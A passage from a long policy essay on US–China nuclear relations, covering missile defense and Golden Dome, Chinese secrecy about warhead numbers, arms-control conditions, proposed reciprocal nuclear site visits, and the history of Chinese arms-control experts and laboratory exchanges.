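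They were also open about the limits of their assurances. They explained several times that defenses in Asia would protect American forces and allies from missiles fired by any country. A Chinese missile fired at a base in Japan would therefore be a legitimate target. The United States denied only that it was trying to neutralize the Chinese missiles that could reach its own territory. The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to maintain when the same radar or ship might contribute to both tasks.

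The Americans argued that technical limits prevented THAAD from threatening China's second-strike capability. Some Chinese participants claimed that North Korea was merely a pretext and that China was the main target. On the evidence Li and Wu provide, the American argument was closer to the truth.

The Americans were least accommodating about formal limits. The Chinese suggested a trade in which they would modernize carefully enough to avoid an arms race and the United States would commit to keeping its missile defense at a low level of effectiveness. Santoro and Gromoll write that Washington had little or no inclination to accept such a limit. This was understandable because North Korea could keep building missiles, and a ceiling that was adequate one year might be too low a few years later.

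A ceiling on interceptors would also have been difficult to design, because it would have reassured China only if China was confident that enough of its warheads would survive a first strike. In the worked example, 44 interceptors are nearly useless against 60 surviving warheads but close to decisive against four. The two governments would therefore also have had to discuss submarines, satellites and conventional missiles, and probably the size of China's force.

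Without limits, China had other ways to respond. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) describes two that American advances might encourage. China could build a larger force that can survive under its existing strategy, or shift to a riskier posture such as launch on warning. Chinese participants openly mentioned the first, warning that China might expand its arsenal and that its no-first-use policy would otherwise become less viable. Several added that, unlike the Soviet Union, China could afford the competition.

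### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious defense, now called Golden Dome. The order called for protection against missile attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly include China. This contradicted the assurance American participants had given throughout the dialogue.

The program the Pentagon is building starts more modestly. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, described two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

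Limiting the first stage to small attacks is unlikely to reassure Beijing, for the same reason the earlier assurances failed. The planned orbital interceptors are a bigger change. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram missiles whose engines are still burning, and calls them the program's most contentious element. They would pass over all of China, so its size would no longer protect missiles based far inland. They could also strike before a missile had released its decoys.

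Golden Dome's space-based interceptors are a long way from working. The full system could need thousands of satellites, because each would spend most of its time away from any given launch site. That system does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

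Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how large the whole program will be. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a defense that would do everything Trump's order calls for. The Pentagon refused to brief the office on its design, so the two estimates may be for very different systems. If Guetlein's figure is about right, the United States is probably not buying the defense that the order describes.

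Money for 2027 is also in doubt. The Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee thought relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success. The committee's bill would add $9.4 billion in regular funding and require an independent cost estimate. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, was unconcerned because Congress had already provided nearly $25 billion. In mid-November the Pentagon still aimed to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028.

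In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called the program "deeply destabilizing". Later that month, after Trump presented the plans at the White House, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to abandon the system and accused it of seeking "absolute security", the same charge that Chinese delegations had made in the dialogue.

It makes sense for China to prepare for Golden Dome even if it doubts the system will work as advertised. Submarines and missiles take many years to develop, so China has to choose the forces it will have in 2035 before it knows what the United States will have built. If it underestimates the defense, it could lose the ability to retaliate, which is a worse outcome than wasting money on extra weapons. That gives China a reason to build more than it may need, and an American promise about the program's purpose would do little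 to change that.

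## Why China withheld warhead numbers and stayed out of arms control

China relied on an enemy's doubt that it could find every Chinese missile, so its delegations were reluctant to say anything that might reduce that doubt. Early in the unofficial dialogue, they said they could reveal little about the size of the arsenal or plans for it. Santoro and Gromoll call this secrecy the greatest obstacle to a more useful exchange. The secrecy also helps explain why Beijing refused official talks.

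### The case for hiding a small arsenal

Secrecy helps a country that plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, because an attacker who doesn't know how many weapons there are or where they are can't be confident of destroying them all. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission*, Santoro (2019) quotes Yao, the retired PLA general, who called relying on opaqueness "a wise choice" for a country that has renounced first use and doesn't want to waste much money on unusable weapons.

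China has an obvious reason to hide where its missiles are. It also has a reason to hide how many warheads it has, because an adversary that knew the total could work out how many it still had to find. Suppose country B has 100 warheads and country A has located 95 of them. If B has published its total, A knows that it has missed five. With 44 interceptors, firing four at each warhead, A can engage 11, so its leaders might think they could cope with five. If B has published nothing, A can't tell whether it has missed five warheads or 55, and 55 would overwhelm its defense.

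Secrecy about warhead numbers protects some forces more than others. France took little risk when it announced in 2008 that it had fewer than 300 warheads, because its deterrent rested mainly on submarines at sea, and a warhead count doesn't help anyone find a submarine. China depended more on land-based missiles that an attacker might locate, so a published total would have been more useful to its enemies. This argument for secrecy applies only to weapons that have to survive an attack, so it doesn't automatically justify other secrets, such as how much AI compute a country has.

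Chinese participants sometimes gave social reasons as well. One compared American questioning to a house guest asking to see the bedroom and then looking in the closets. Others attributed China's reluctance to its culture. These remarks show how irritating the questions were, but the military argument explains much better why China discussed some subjects and not others.

### The American reply

The Americans thought secrecy made both countries less safe. If country A can't rule out that country B has 150 warheads, A may buy enough weapons and interceptors to deal with 150, even if B has only 100. B sees A's purchases and builds more. In a crisis, each may also misjudge what the other is able or willing to do.

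China knowingly accepted a greater risk of misperception. According to Santoro and Gromoll, Beijing preferred this to any possibility of making its retaliatory force more vulnerable. That preference is reasonable for the weaker side.

The evidence that secrecy led to worst-case planning is mixed. In 2019, when experts put China's stockpile at about 290 warheads, Santoro noted that a few estimates ran from 1,600 to 3,000. But most experts dismissed the higher figures as speculation, so they were not assuming the worst about the existing arsenal despite the uncertainty.

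Uncertainty about the future size of China's arsenal did more harm, because satellites can help analysts count existing missiles but can't show how large the arsenal will become. Chinese officials would not say how many warheads would be enough, even in unofficial meetings. China was also the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that had not ruled out producing more nuclear material for weapons. Americans worried that it would "sprint to nuclear parity" while the United States and Russia were reducing their arsenals.

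Hiding future plans also gave China less protection, because an attacker can't target a warhead that nobody has built yet. In the volume Roberts edited, Yao records that the Americans wanted China to declare a cap on the growth of its arsenal. China could have done this without revealing where its missiles were. A cap would have limited its freedom to respond to American missile defenses, which is a serious objection, but a different one from the Chinese delegations' usual argument that secrecy kept their existing weapons safe.

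The Americans also pointed out that even the Soviet Union had accepted very intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Chinese replied that Moscow could risk being open because it had as many weapons as Washington. This is a fair answer about nuclear forces, but it doesn't explain why China also withheld information about its missile defenses, which would hardly have helped anyone find a Chinese nuclear missile. Chinese participants pressed the Americans for technical details of US missile defenses, then deflected questions about China's own program by saying it was mainly a way to keep up with the technology.

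### What China did disclose

The Chinese participants wanted credit for being open about doctrine and policy. They deserved some, because China disclosed much more about why it had nuclear weapons than about the weapons themselves.

| Kind of information | What China disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | No-first-use, and retaliation only after a nuclear attack | How the pledge shapes operational plans |
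| Numbers | No official total | How many warheads it has, and of which types |
| Locations | Almost nothing | Where missile units and submarines operate |
| Future plans | The reasons for modernization and something of its direction | The intended size and composition of the force |

According to Santoro, outsiders long had to infer China's nuclear strategy from leaders' statements and internal military texts. The 2006 defense white paper was the first to name a "self-defense nuclear strategy", which aimed for a "lean and effective" force. Chinese participants briefed the Americans on later white papers, and the Americans briefed them on US nuclear reviews. But a "lean" force could have 200 warheads or 1,000. According to Yao, the Americans complained about missing information on budgets, deployments and the "end state" of the arsenal. They also wanted to know how the PLA put no-first-use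 into practice.

The nuclear scientist Hu Side went further in his briefing on modernization by discussing the weapons program itself. Yao doesn't describe what he said, so outsiders can't tell whether Hu gave any figures.

Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese did provide considerable information over the years about their forces and thinking. But other governments can't hold China to these private remarks as they could to a published number.

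### Trust first or disclosure first

The Chinese said the two countries needed more trust before China could be more open. The Americans thought openness would build trust, since secrecy made many people in the United States suspect that China was hiding something important. They noted that the United States had made treaties with the Soviet Union without trusting it, and would have needed to verify them even if it had. They concluded that trust and disclosure could develop together.

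The Americans were right about the Cold War, but they were asking China to take a bigger risk than they were taking. China couldn't take back its warhead numbers once it had published them, and any trust it gained in return could disappear with the next election or arms sale. China therefore had reason to want something more durable than goodwill, which a formal agreement could offer.

The two sides also disagreed about who should start building confidence. After the 1990s exchanges between weapons laboratories collapsed, Chinese experts argued that leaders had to go first. The way China makes nuclear policy supports their argument. Santoro explains that Party leaders let senior officers develop conventional military strategy but never gave them authority over nuclear strategy. That authority remains with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Even if the unofficial dialogue persuaded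 a PLA general that China should publish its warhead total, the general would have no power to publish it.

Trump and Xi's meetings in 2026 are an early test of the Chinese argument. After their talks in Beijing in May, Trump said he had received "a very positive response" to the idea of "denuclearization". Arms Control Today noted that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit didn't mention nuclear arms control. The presidents met again in September, and at Shenzhen in November they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. By early December China had published nothing new about the size of its force. Contact between leaders has not been enough to produce disclosure so far, though it may be necessary.

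### Conditions that kept changing

China also had to decide whether to accept limits on its weapons. It has always said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first, but Santoro and Gromoll show that its terms changed several times:

- In 1982, China said it would join arms control talks after Washington and Moscow stopped testing, manufacturing and deploying nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by 50 percent.
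- In 1988, it said that 50 percent was not enough and that "drastic reductions" would have to follow.
- In 1995, it asked for cuts "far beyond" those under discussion, an end to tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons and missile defenses, and a joint no-first-use pledge.
- Since then, it has said that it will join when conditions are ripe.

Santoro and Gromoll accuse China of moving the goalposts, and the timing of the 1988 change supports them. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to halve their long-range nuclear forces, so China's original figure was beginning to look achievable. But China had a reasonable case for demanding deeper cuts, because halving the 1982 stockpiles would have left each superpower with more than 10,000 warheads, many times China's total.

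The US and Russian stockpiles, at a little over 5,000 warheads each, are now less than a quarter of their 1982 size. Both countries have cut well beyond the 50 percent China originally asked for, although they never met its demand to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. China's current wording cannot be tested this way because it contains no number, and only China can say when conditions are ripe. Britain and France, whose arsenals were much closer in size to China's, reduced theirs without waiting for the superpowers to reach a particular level.

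In the unofficial meetings, the Chinese added that serious negotiations would have to include India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognized nuclear powers. This made some sense for China, which has a nuclear-armed rival in India. But the Chinese participants must have known that it would also have made an agreement almost impossible.

Beijing still rejects three-way talks on reductions. In February 2026, European Pravda's *Reuters* (2026) reported that American officials were about to meet a Chinese delegation in Geneva to discuss a possible multilateral arms control treaty. But *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, describes China's official position in October as still being that asking it to join the United States and Russia in disarmament talks is unfair, unreasonable and unworkable. Trump said in November that China had asked him about giving up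 2,000 American weapons. If so, that would be a rare return to a specific number.

### The appeal of "structured verification"

In the early years of the dialogue, the Chinese said they had nothing to learn from US–Soviet arms control. They later became curious about it, asking how governments check that others are keeping a treaty and suggesting that Chinese representatives observe US–Russian negotiations and mock inspections. In 2016, Santoro and Gromoll noticed a new urgency. The Chinese reported that the PLA had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to reduce their forces before China could negotiate.

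The Chinese worried that US–Russian arms control would collapse. Some participants said that if the two countries then built up their forces, China might have to do the same. The Chinese also admitted knowing little about how countries use satellites and other remote sensors to monitor agreements, and they expected this to put them at a disadvantage.

Several participants later suggested that China might accept "structured verification" (checks on specific items under a narrow agreement) more easily than general openness. A general request for transparency has no obvious end, because each answer can lead to another question. An agreement specifies what inspectors may see and obliges the other side to allow the same checks. An agreement could also be easier to defend in Beijing. Santoro and Gromoll thought a compromise in negotiations that included Russia would look less like giving in to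 American pressure.

They also thought that structured verification might reveal at least as much relevant information as general openness. But to verify a limit on warheads, China would probably have to declare how many it had and let inspectors visit the places where it kept them, which would reveal the facts it most wanted to hide. An agreement on launch notifications or nuclear testing would require neither, so structured verification was most promising for agreements that did not limit the size of the arsenal.

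Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests space as another strategic subject the two governments could discuss without mentioning their stockpiles. Verification could still be a problem. The United States opposed a treaty on space weapons that China and Russia proposed in 2008, because it didn't believe anyone could verify compliance effectively.

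Santoro and Gromoll suspect that American arguments in the dialogue helped make the Chinese more receptive to verification. This is possible, but the Chinese themselves pointed to the troubles of US–Russian arms control. Their interest didn't lead to negotiations, and China has never published the force level the PLA was supposed to identify.

### A white paper and two missile tests

China's November 2025 arms control white paper restates no-first-use and says that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level required for national security, but it still doesn't say how many warheads that is.

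China has been more willing to give notice of individual missile tests, though not consistently. It notified Washington of a test in September 2024. On July 6, 2026, it fired a missile from a nuclear submarine into the South Pacific. The Straits Times' *China missile test raises nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026) reports that, according to New Zealand, China informed Pacific nations two hours before the launch. Japan also received advance notice, but it was unclear whether the United States did. Australia and New Zealand complained that the warning was too short, according to ABC News' *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026).

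The State Department responded by asking China to commit to regular notification of long-range missile and space launches. China has had such an agreement with Russia since 2009, so it evidently doesn't regard launch notices as a threat to its deterrent. It has preferred to decide case by case whether to notify Washington.

Chinese publicity about the 2026 test was also selective. Zhao Lei's *China conducts flight test of nuclear-capable missile in the Pacific* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gives the launch time as 12:01 pm and says the missile could carry a nuclear warhead, but places the submarine only in an "unidentified sea area". Telling readers that China could fire a long-range missile from a submarine strengthens deterrence, but disclosing where the submarine was might have helped an enemy find the next one.

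The test also weakens China's case for hiding its warhead total. Lyle Morris, who took part in the 2024 Shanghai meeting, told reporters that the test pointed toward a much more survivable force at sea, able to reach the continental United States from near China's coast. If so, China is moving closer to the position that allowed France to announce a figure.

### The proposed visits to nuclear sites

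On October 6, 2026, CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said China had first raised the idea in meetings with US officials earlier in the year. The two sides had discussed visits to US Department of Energy national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and to their Chinese equivalents. The Russian state agency Sputnik, summarizing the report in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), adds that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Trump and Xi did not discuss the idea when they met in September.

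As far as public evidence shows, the governments have not agreed on any visit. CNN described the discussions as preliminary and informal. On October 9, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm them and say whether China was willing to exchange visits. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the reports did not match the facts, according to Phoenix TV's *中美是否将互访核设施？外交部回应* (2026). She could have meant that there were no discussions, or that CNN had some details wrong, such as who proposed the visits. On November 2, the Russian state outlet Vesti still described the visits as possible in *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (2026). The Shenzhen declaration later that month didn't mention them.

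China has recently shown foreigners other nuclear sites. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing, and in July it hosted NTI's unofficial meeting at a nuclear security training center. Neither site is part of China's nuclear deterrent. A visit to a working weapons laboratory would be a much bigger step, although American scientists made such visits in the 1990s.

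Reciprocal visits would suit China better than publishing a warhead total. The two countries could exchange laboratory visits one for one despite their unequal arsenals, and each host could control what its guests saw. American visitors would probably learn little about how many warheads China had or where it kept them.

Visits to test sites might be more useful. Washington accuses China of conducting a small nuclear explosion in 2020. China also has reason to ask questions, because in October 2025 Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes. A single visit years later probably couldn't settle what happened in 2020, but repeated visits with agreed instruments could make secret tests harder to conduct. They would also come close to the structured verification that Chinese participants had described.

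## How China's arms control experts were trained and how far they were heard

If China and the United States exchange visits between their weapons laboratories, China will have experienced people to plan them, which it largely lacked in the mid-1980s. Its arms control experts came largely from the weapons program, and American universities and laboratories did much to train them. They became good at explaining each country's nuclear policy to the other. Their influence on China's own leaders is far less certain.

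### Weapons scientists at a square table

In May 1988 the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky met in Beijing with about 30 Chinese scientists and defense analysts. He was advising China on a particle collider, but he also chaired the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences. CISAC had held private talks with Soviet scientists since 1981, and Panofsky wanted a similar dialogue with China. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) draws on Panofsky's diary, in which he called the list of attendees "somewhat frightening" because several of them worked directly on nuclear weapons. One was Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

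Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons program and the person whose approval mattered most, stayed away. He had practical reasons to be interested. In 1963 he had written a report for Premier Zhou Enlai that called the partial test ban "a big scam" aimed at China. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the people who ran the weapons program and decided that China would stop testing in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that diplomacy could suddenly change their work. They expected Washington to push next for a ban on all tests, and they wanted to know what was coming. Wang thinks they may also have wanted arms control for its own sake.

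The Chinese scientists first asked Panofsky who paid for CISAC. Private foundations did, and China had nothing comparable. One Chinese speaker worried that scientists who took government money for such meetings could not claim to be independent. Panofsky replied that the Soviet scientists had the same problem and that informal talks were still worthwhile.

Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission to begin the dialogue. In October 1988 a CISAC delegation met six Chinese experts for two days. One of them was Hu Side, the weapons scientist who later briefed the Track 1.5 dialogue on China's arsenal. He recalled that they reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. The Chinese scientists were therefore not independent, but they could pass on anything the Americans told them to the head of the weapons program the same evening.

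The talks lapsed after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and resumed in California in October 1991. By then China had set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, with Zhu as chairman. All its members were government employees. The dialogue was still running in 2020, after the Pentagon had stopped paying for its own dialogue. According to the National Academies, they discuss nuclear arms control with China's weapons establishment and cybersecurity with military institutes.

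### From warhead physics to arms control

Chinese weapons institutes began sending scientists to other international meetings at about the same time. According to Li, the scientists first chose technical subjects, such as the effects of nuclear war and ways to verify reductions, because they could discuss these with graphs and formulas as they would at any scientific conference. They moved on to policy as they gained confidence.

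The Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing became one of the main places where China's arms control experts trained. IAPCM does theoretical research on warheads for the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, and it also set up an arms control division. Chinese institutes sent young scientists to Princeton, MIT, Stanford and the University of Maryland, and to a center for monitoring technology at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories. They applied to foreign foundations for some of the money, although Zhu declined to do so.

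Li Bin's career followed this route. He earned a doctorate at IAPCM, held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton, directed IAPCM's arms control division and served on China's delegation to the test ban negotiations. He then founded an arms control program at Tsinghua University, and by 2011 he was also working at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Others, such as Sun Xiangli, stayed closer to the weapons program. Sun was a master's student at IAPCM in 1994, later held visiting appointments at Stanford and then directed arms control research at the weapons academy's center for strategic studies.

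Officers of the Second Artillery started later. According to Li, its first observers at the Track 1.5 meetings mostly handled foreign affairs, and the officers who later spoke there taught strategy at its colleges. One Second Artillery participant afterwards published an article arguing that excessive secrecy showed a lack of self-confidence. The meetings also led the missile officers and experts from other Chinese institutions to meet beforehand and compare positions.

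Li concludes that expertise explains why the scientists were so much readier to talk than the missile officers. He rules out secrecy and foreign pressure as explanations because both groups faced them. This is only partly convincing, because a physicist can discuss verification at length without saying anything about China's forces, whereas Americans wanted to ask missile officers about deployments and war plans, which China was least willing to reveal.

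### The laboratory exchanges

Contact between the weapons laboratories began before 1991, Wheeler's date for the first American invitation. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, an earlier director, toured China's Lop Nur test site in 1982 as a private citizen and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. Agnew's hosts asked for American help with electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

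In 1994 the two sides began turning these contacts into a formal program. Hecker's main Chinese contact advised him that a visiting scientist could deal directly with the weapons academy, but an official would have to go through the military's science commission, with "no mixing". After a visit that October, the Chinese suggested subjects including laser fusion, shock waves and computational physics. But Washington did mix science with official business. Six government bodies supervised the American scientists, and the State Department at first limited the work to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials.

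Hecker found the bureaucracy stifling and thinks Los Alamos lost its close ties to Chinese weapons scientists because of it. But the US government had reason to be careful, because research on laser fusion and shock waves also helps a country maintain and improve warheads without testing them. And in the week Hecker's team visited the weapons academy, China tested a device that helped it develop a new generation of warheads, though Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

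The narrower program still led to practical joint projects, which began in 1997 and covered subjects such as export controls and technologies for verifying agreements. In June 1998 American and Chinese scientists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear materials.

### The Cox Report

A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox was by then investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US nuclear weapons.

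In March 1999 the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, for security violations. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers Lee's violations egregious, but argues that Americans who attribute China's arsenal mainly to theft badly underestimate Chinese science. Hecker helped create the exchanges, so he is not a neutral judge of them. But the program's workshops can't have been the source of the W-88 information, because the informant appeared in 1995, before the first workshops took place. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, because Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since 1978.

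American nuclear scientists were in China when the public version of the report appeared in May 1999. Wheeler recounts that Hu Side, then head of the weapons academy, opened a dinner for them with a prepared speech attacking the report. He also denounced the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month, and reportedly said that the United States had "seriously and probably permanently damaged" the exchanges.

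The weapons academy and its institutes then said they would resume the exchanges only if the US government formally acknowledged that the earlier ones had been beneficial. It had not done so by 2011. Individual Chinese scientists still met their American counterparts at other dialogues, so the report did much more harm to joint technical work than to discussions between scientists.

Chinese experts also learned from it that Americans could later treat an approved exchange as cover for spying. More than twenty years afterwards, in the volume Roberts edited, Li Bin was still asking for a political assurance that nuclear dialogues were legal and mutually beneficial.

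### Why "deterrence" sounded like blackmail

The two sides could also misunderstand each other's terms. American specialists use "deterrence" to mean threatening retaliation to prevent an attack, and "compellence" to mean forcing an enemy to do something it doesn't want to do. *Weishe*, the Chinese word for "deterrence", could suggest both. Yao, the retired general, has explained that China long rejected the concept of nuclear deterrence because it associated the term with stronger powers blackmailing China.

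Santoro recalls that Chinese experts refused to say their country was modernizing its arsenal to "strengthen deterrence". To them, this would have meant admitting that China wanted to bully the United States. An American who didn't know this could easily have concluded that China was hiding its real purpose.

CISAC and the Chinese scientists' group began work on a glossary in 2006. A small team from each country drafted definitions and exchanged them by email. The teams, which included Hu Side and Sun Xiangli on the Chinese side, met three times to settle the text, and outside experts reviewed it. The two groups published the glossary in Washington and Beijing in 2008, with about 1,000 terms in English and Chinese.

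Most of its definitions are about a sentence long, which is enough for a piece of equipment but not for an idea like deterrence. Wheeler thought that discussing the definitions was therefore useful in itself, and the Track 1.5 participants did a lot of this in their early years.

The glossary had one likely effect on official diplomacy. Chinese participants told Americans several times that their experience with it, and with the Track 1.5 sessions on terminology, had made China willing to lead the five recognized nuclear powers in writing their own glossary, which the five governments later published. This is a rare case in which participants themselves traced official work to the unofficial meetings, although writing the official glossary did not require China to reveal anything about its forces.

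### What the experts contributed to the test ban

The strongest case for the experts' influence is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which China helped negotiate from 1994 to 1996. Li says that wide contact between American and Chinese experts significantly helped the negotiations.

The scientists had started discussing the subject years earlier. At the October 1988 meeting, Hu Side explained why banning only tests above ten kilotons would have little military effect. Weapons designers mainly need to test the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and its yield is usually below ten kilotons. American and Chinese weapons scientists could follow that argument equally well, whatever their governments' policies.

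They also argued about "peaceful nuclear explosions", nuclear blasts used for civilian purposes. The physicist He Zuoxiu defended them, and CISAC's members tried to change his mind by pointing to American and Soviet failures. He Zuoxiu eventually turned against the idea, but said that worries about radioactive pollution had persuaded him, not the Americans. China gave up its claim to a right to such explosions when it joined the test ban. Wang writes that the dialogue "may" have helped convince China to sign, and that the effect of the argument about peaceful explosions is difficult to judge without better access to Chinese archives.

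China's weapons program also had time to prepare. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, then a vice president of the weapons academy, told Hecker that China would certainly sign the test ban, but only after a few more tests. Hecker cites Hui Zhang of Harvard, who describes China's tests between 1992 and 1996 as instrumental in modernizing its arsenal. So the experts probably did more to prepare China for a test ban than to persuade its leaders to accept one, which was roughly what Zhu had wanted from them in 1988.

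### Advice the Party did not take

The experts had much less success in persuading China to join official nuclear talks. Party leaders rejected their apparently unanimous advice to accept the Obama administration's invitation, and by 2018 it was clear to Roberts that Beijing was not listening to them on this question. Roberts also thought that some of the experts wanted talks in order to understand and reduce nuclear risks, while others mainly wanted another place to condemn American policy.

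The evidence for this episode is what Chinese experts told Americans. They may have sounded more enthusiastic to their guests than they did in Beijing, and no Chinese document that would settle the matter is public. But their account fits what happened, since the leadership did not accept the invitation.

The outcome also counts against Li's view that a lack of expertise was the main obstacle. In 2011 he expected the Second Artillery's growing knowledge to lay the foundation for a high-level dialogue between the two militaries "in the near future". Its officers became more capable participants, but the dialogue did not follow. Experts could help with a test ban because the leadership faced a treaty and needed technical advice about it, whereas opening nuclear talks with Washington was a political choice.

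Leaders may have been more willing to listen when the experts were pessimistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a meeting in Shanghai where one Chinese participant said that the chance to avoid an arms race had passed and blamed the United States. Others were less gloomy but not encouraging. According to the group, senior officials received a summary of the experts' opinions, which very likely contributed to China's decision to suspend official talks (probably the suspension of July 2024). The summary's influence is an inference, and Beijing's anger over arms for Taiwan is enough to explain the suspension. If the inference is right, the experts were heard that time, and their advice made official talks less likely.

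### Who invested more, and who gained

In Roberts's assessment, China put a higher priority on training experts for this dialogue than the United States did. When the Track 1.5 meetings began, Chinese participants knew little about the bilateral military relationship or the vocabulary for discussing it. Fifteen years later there were many more of them, including many young people and people from many new institutions. The United States had replaced experts who retired or moved to other subjects but had not increased the total, and about as many American institutions worked on these questions as twenty years before.

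Roberts gives no head counts, and China started with far fewer experts, so faster growth does not prove that it ended up with more. American institutions also provided much of the early training. But the claim is plausible for the narrower subject of US–China nuclear relations. Roberts says American thinking about China often seemed underdeveloped because US nuclear policy focused mainly on Russia, and missile defense on North Korea. China has kept bringing in new people. It sent 17 participants to the Shanghai meeting, along with a group of young scientists and analysts.

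Some American experts object that China gained more from these exchanges because it learned to criticize US policy much more effectively. They are right that its criticism improved. Chinese papers on missile defense were far more specific than a general complaint about American hegemony, and some Chinese experts openly valued dialogue as a platform for such arguments.

But precise criticism was also more useful to the Americans who heard it. Wheeler writes that most Americans learned only from a series of Chinese presentations that China worried about US Navy ships using advanced interceptors near the American coast. They had not realized this earlier because the Navy did not routinely expect to station ships there for that purpose.

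The Chinese experts also became franker about their own country. In May 1988 Panofsky criticized American nuclear doctrine in front of his hosts, but none of the Chinese speakers directly questioned any part of Chinese policy. Twenty years later, Chinese participants argued about no-first-use in front of the Americans, which suggests that their training had taught them more than how to attack US policy.

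American experts had trouble influencing their own government too. Roberts found that by 2020 the United States had not changed its assurances to China to reflect what the meetings had revealed.

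## What Chinese analysts say the United States did wrong

Washington's failure to adjust its assurances is also one of the main Chinese complaints about how it handled the talks. American organizers often complained that their Chinese counterparts were too passive. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, argues that the Chinese had more reason to complain, because the US government kept obstructing the dialogues. Most of the critics wanted dialogue to continue, so they had reason to identify the problems accurately. But Chinese analysts can criticize Washington in print much more freely than Beijing, so they probably understate China's part in the failures.

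### Making transparency the goal

In the volume Roberts edited, Li Bin wrote that transparency "is a tool to reach stability" and should not be the objective. By that standard, a disclosure is worth having only if it makes someone less likely to strike first or build more weapons, and some disclosures could do the opposite. If transparency were the objective, a meeting would succeed whenever China revealed something.

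American experts have proposed greater openness, launch notifications and fail-safe reviews. Jiang (2026), in *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?*, calls such measures stopgaps unless Washington first acknowledges mutual vulnerability, and warns that the United States could use shared information to threaten China or attack its leadership. Zhu (2024), of the Grandview Institution in Beijing, objects to equal openness in *Talk, Talk, Talk* because the United States had about ten times as many warheads as China. Zhu says China proposed "gradual, fair, acceptable and nonreciprocal transparency", but Washington would not endorse it.

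Some Chinese experts thought China was more open than the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2011) summary of a discussion between Li Bin and the American analyst Gregory Kulacki. In the unofficial dialogue, they complained that the United States would not say how much missile defense would be "enough". They argued that a weaker country has more to fear from hidden intentions, so the stronger country should do more to explain its own.

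The Americans can fairly answer that they did not want disclosure for its own sake. Santoro and Gromoll write that Washington sought official talks to build confidence, strengthen stability and avoid miscalculations that could lead to an arms race or war, and that greater Chinese openness would be a further benefit. Li Bin's own proposal, an exchange of assurances, would also need some openness to be believable.

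The Brookings essay inadvertently supports the American case. It concedes that once American detection improved, hiding the number of warheads was no longer enough to protect China's force, so China turned to mobile missiles and submarines, which are less endangered by a published total. Jiang's warning is also hard to apply to launch notices, which China already exchanges with Russia. Li Bin's principle is sound, but it justifies withholding particular facts, not secrecy in general.

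### Using a model built for Moscow

In 2020 the Trump administration repeatedly invited China to join its negotiations with Russia on New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. Li Bin objected that the treaty's counting rule "cannot apply to China's nuclear force".

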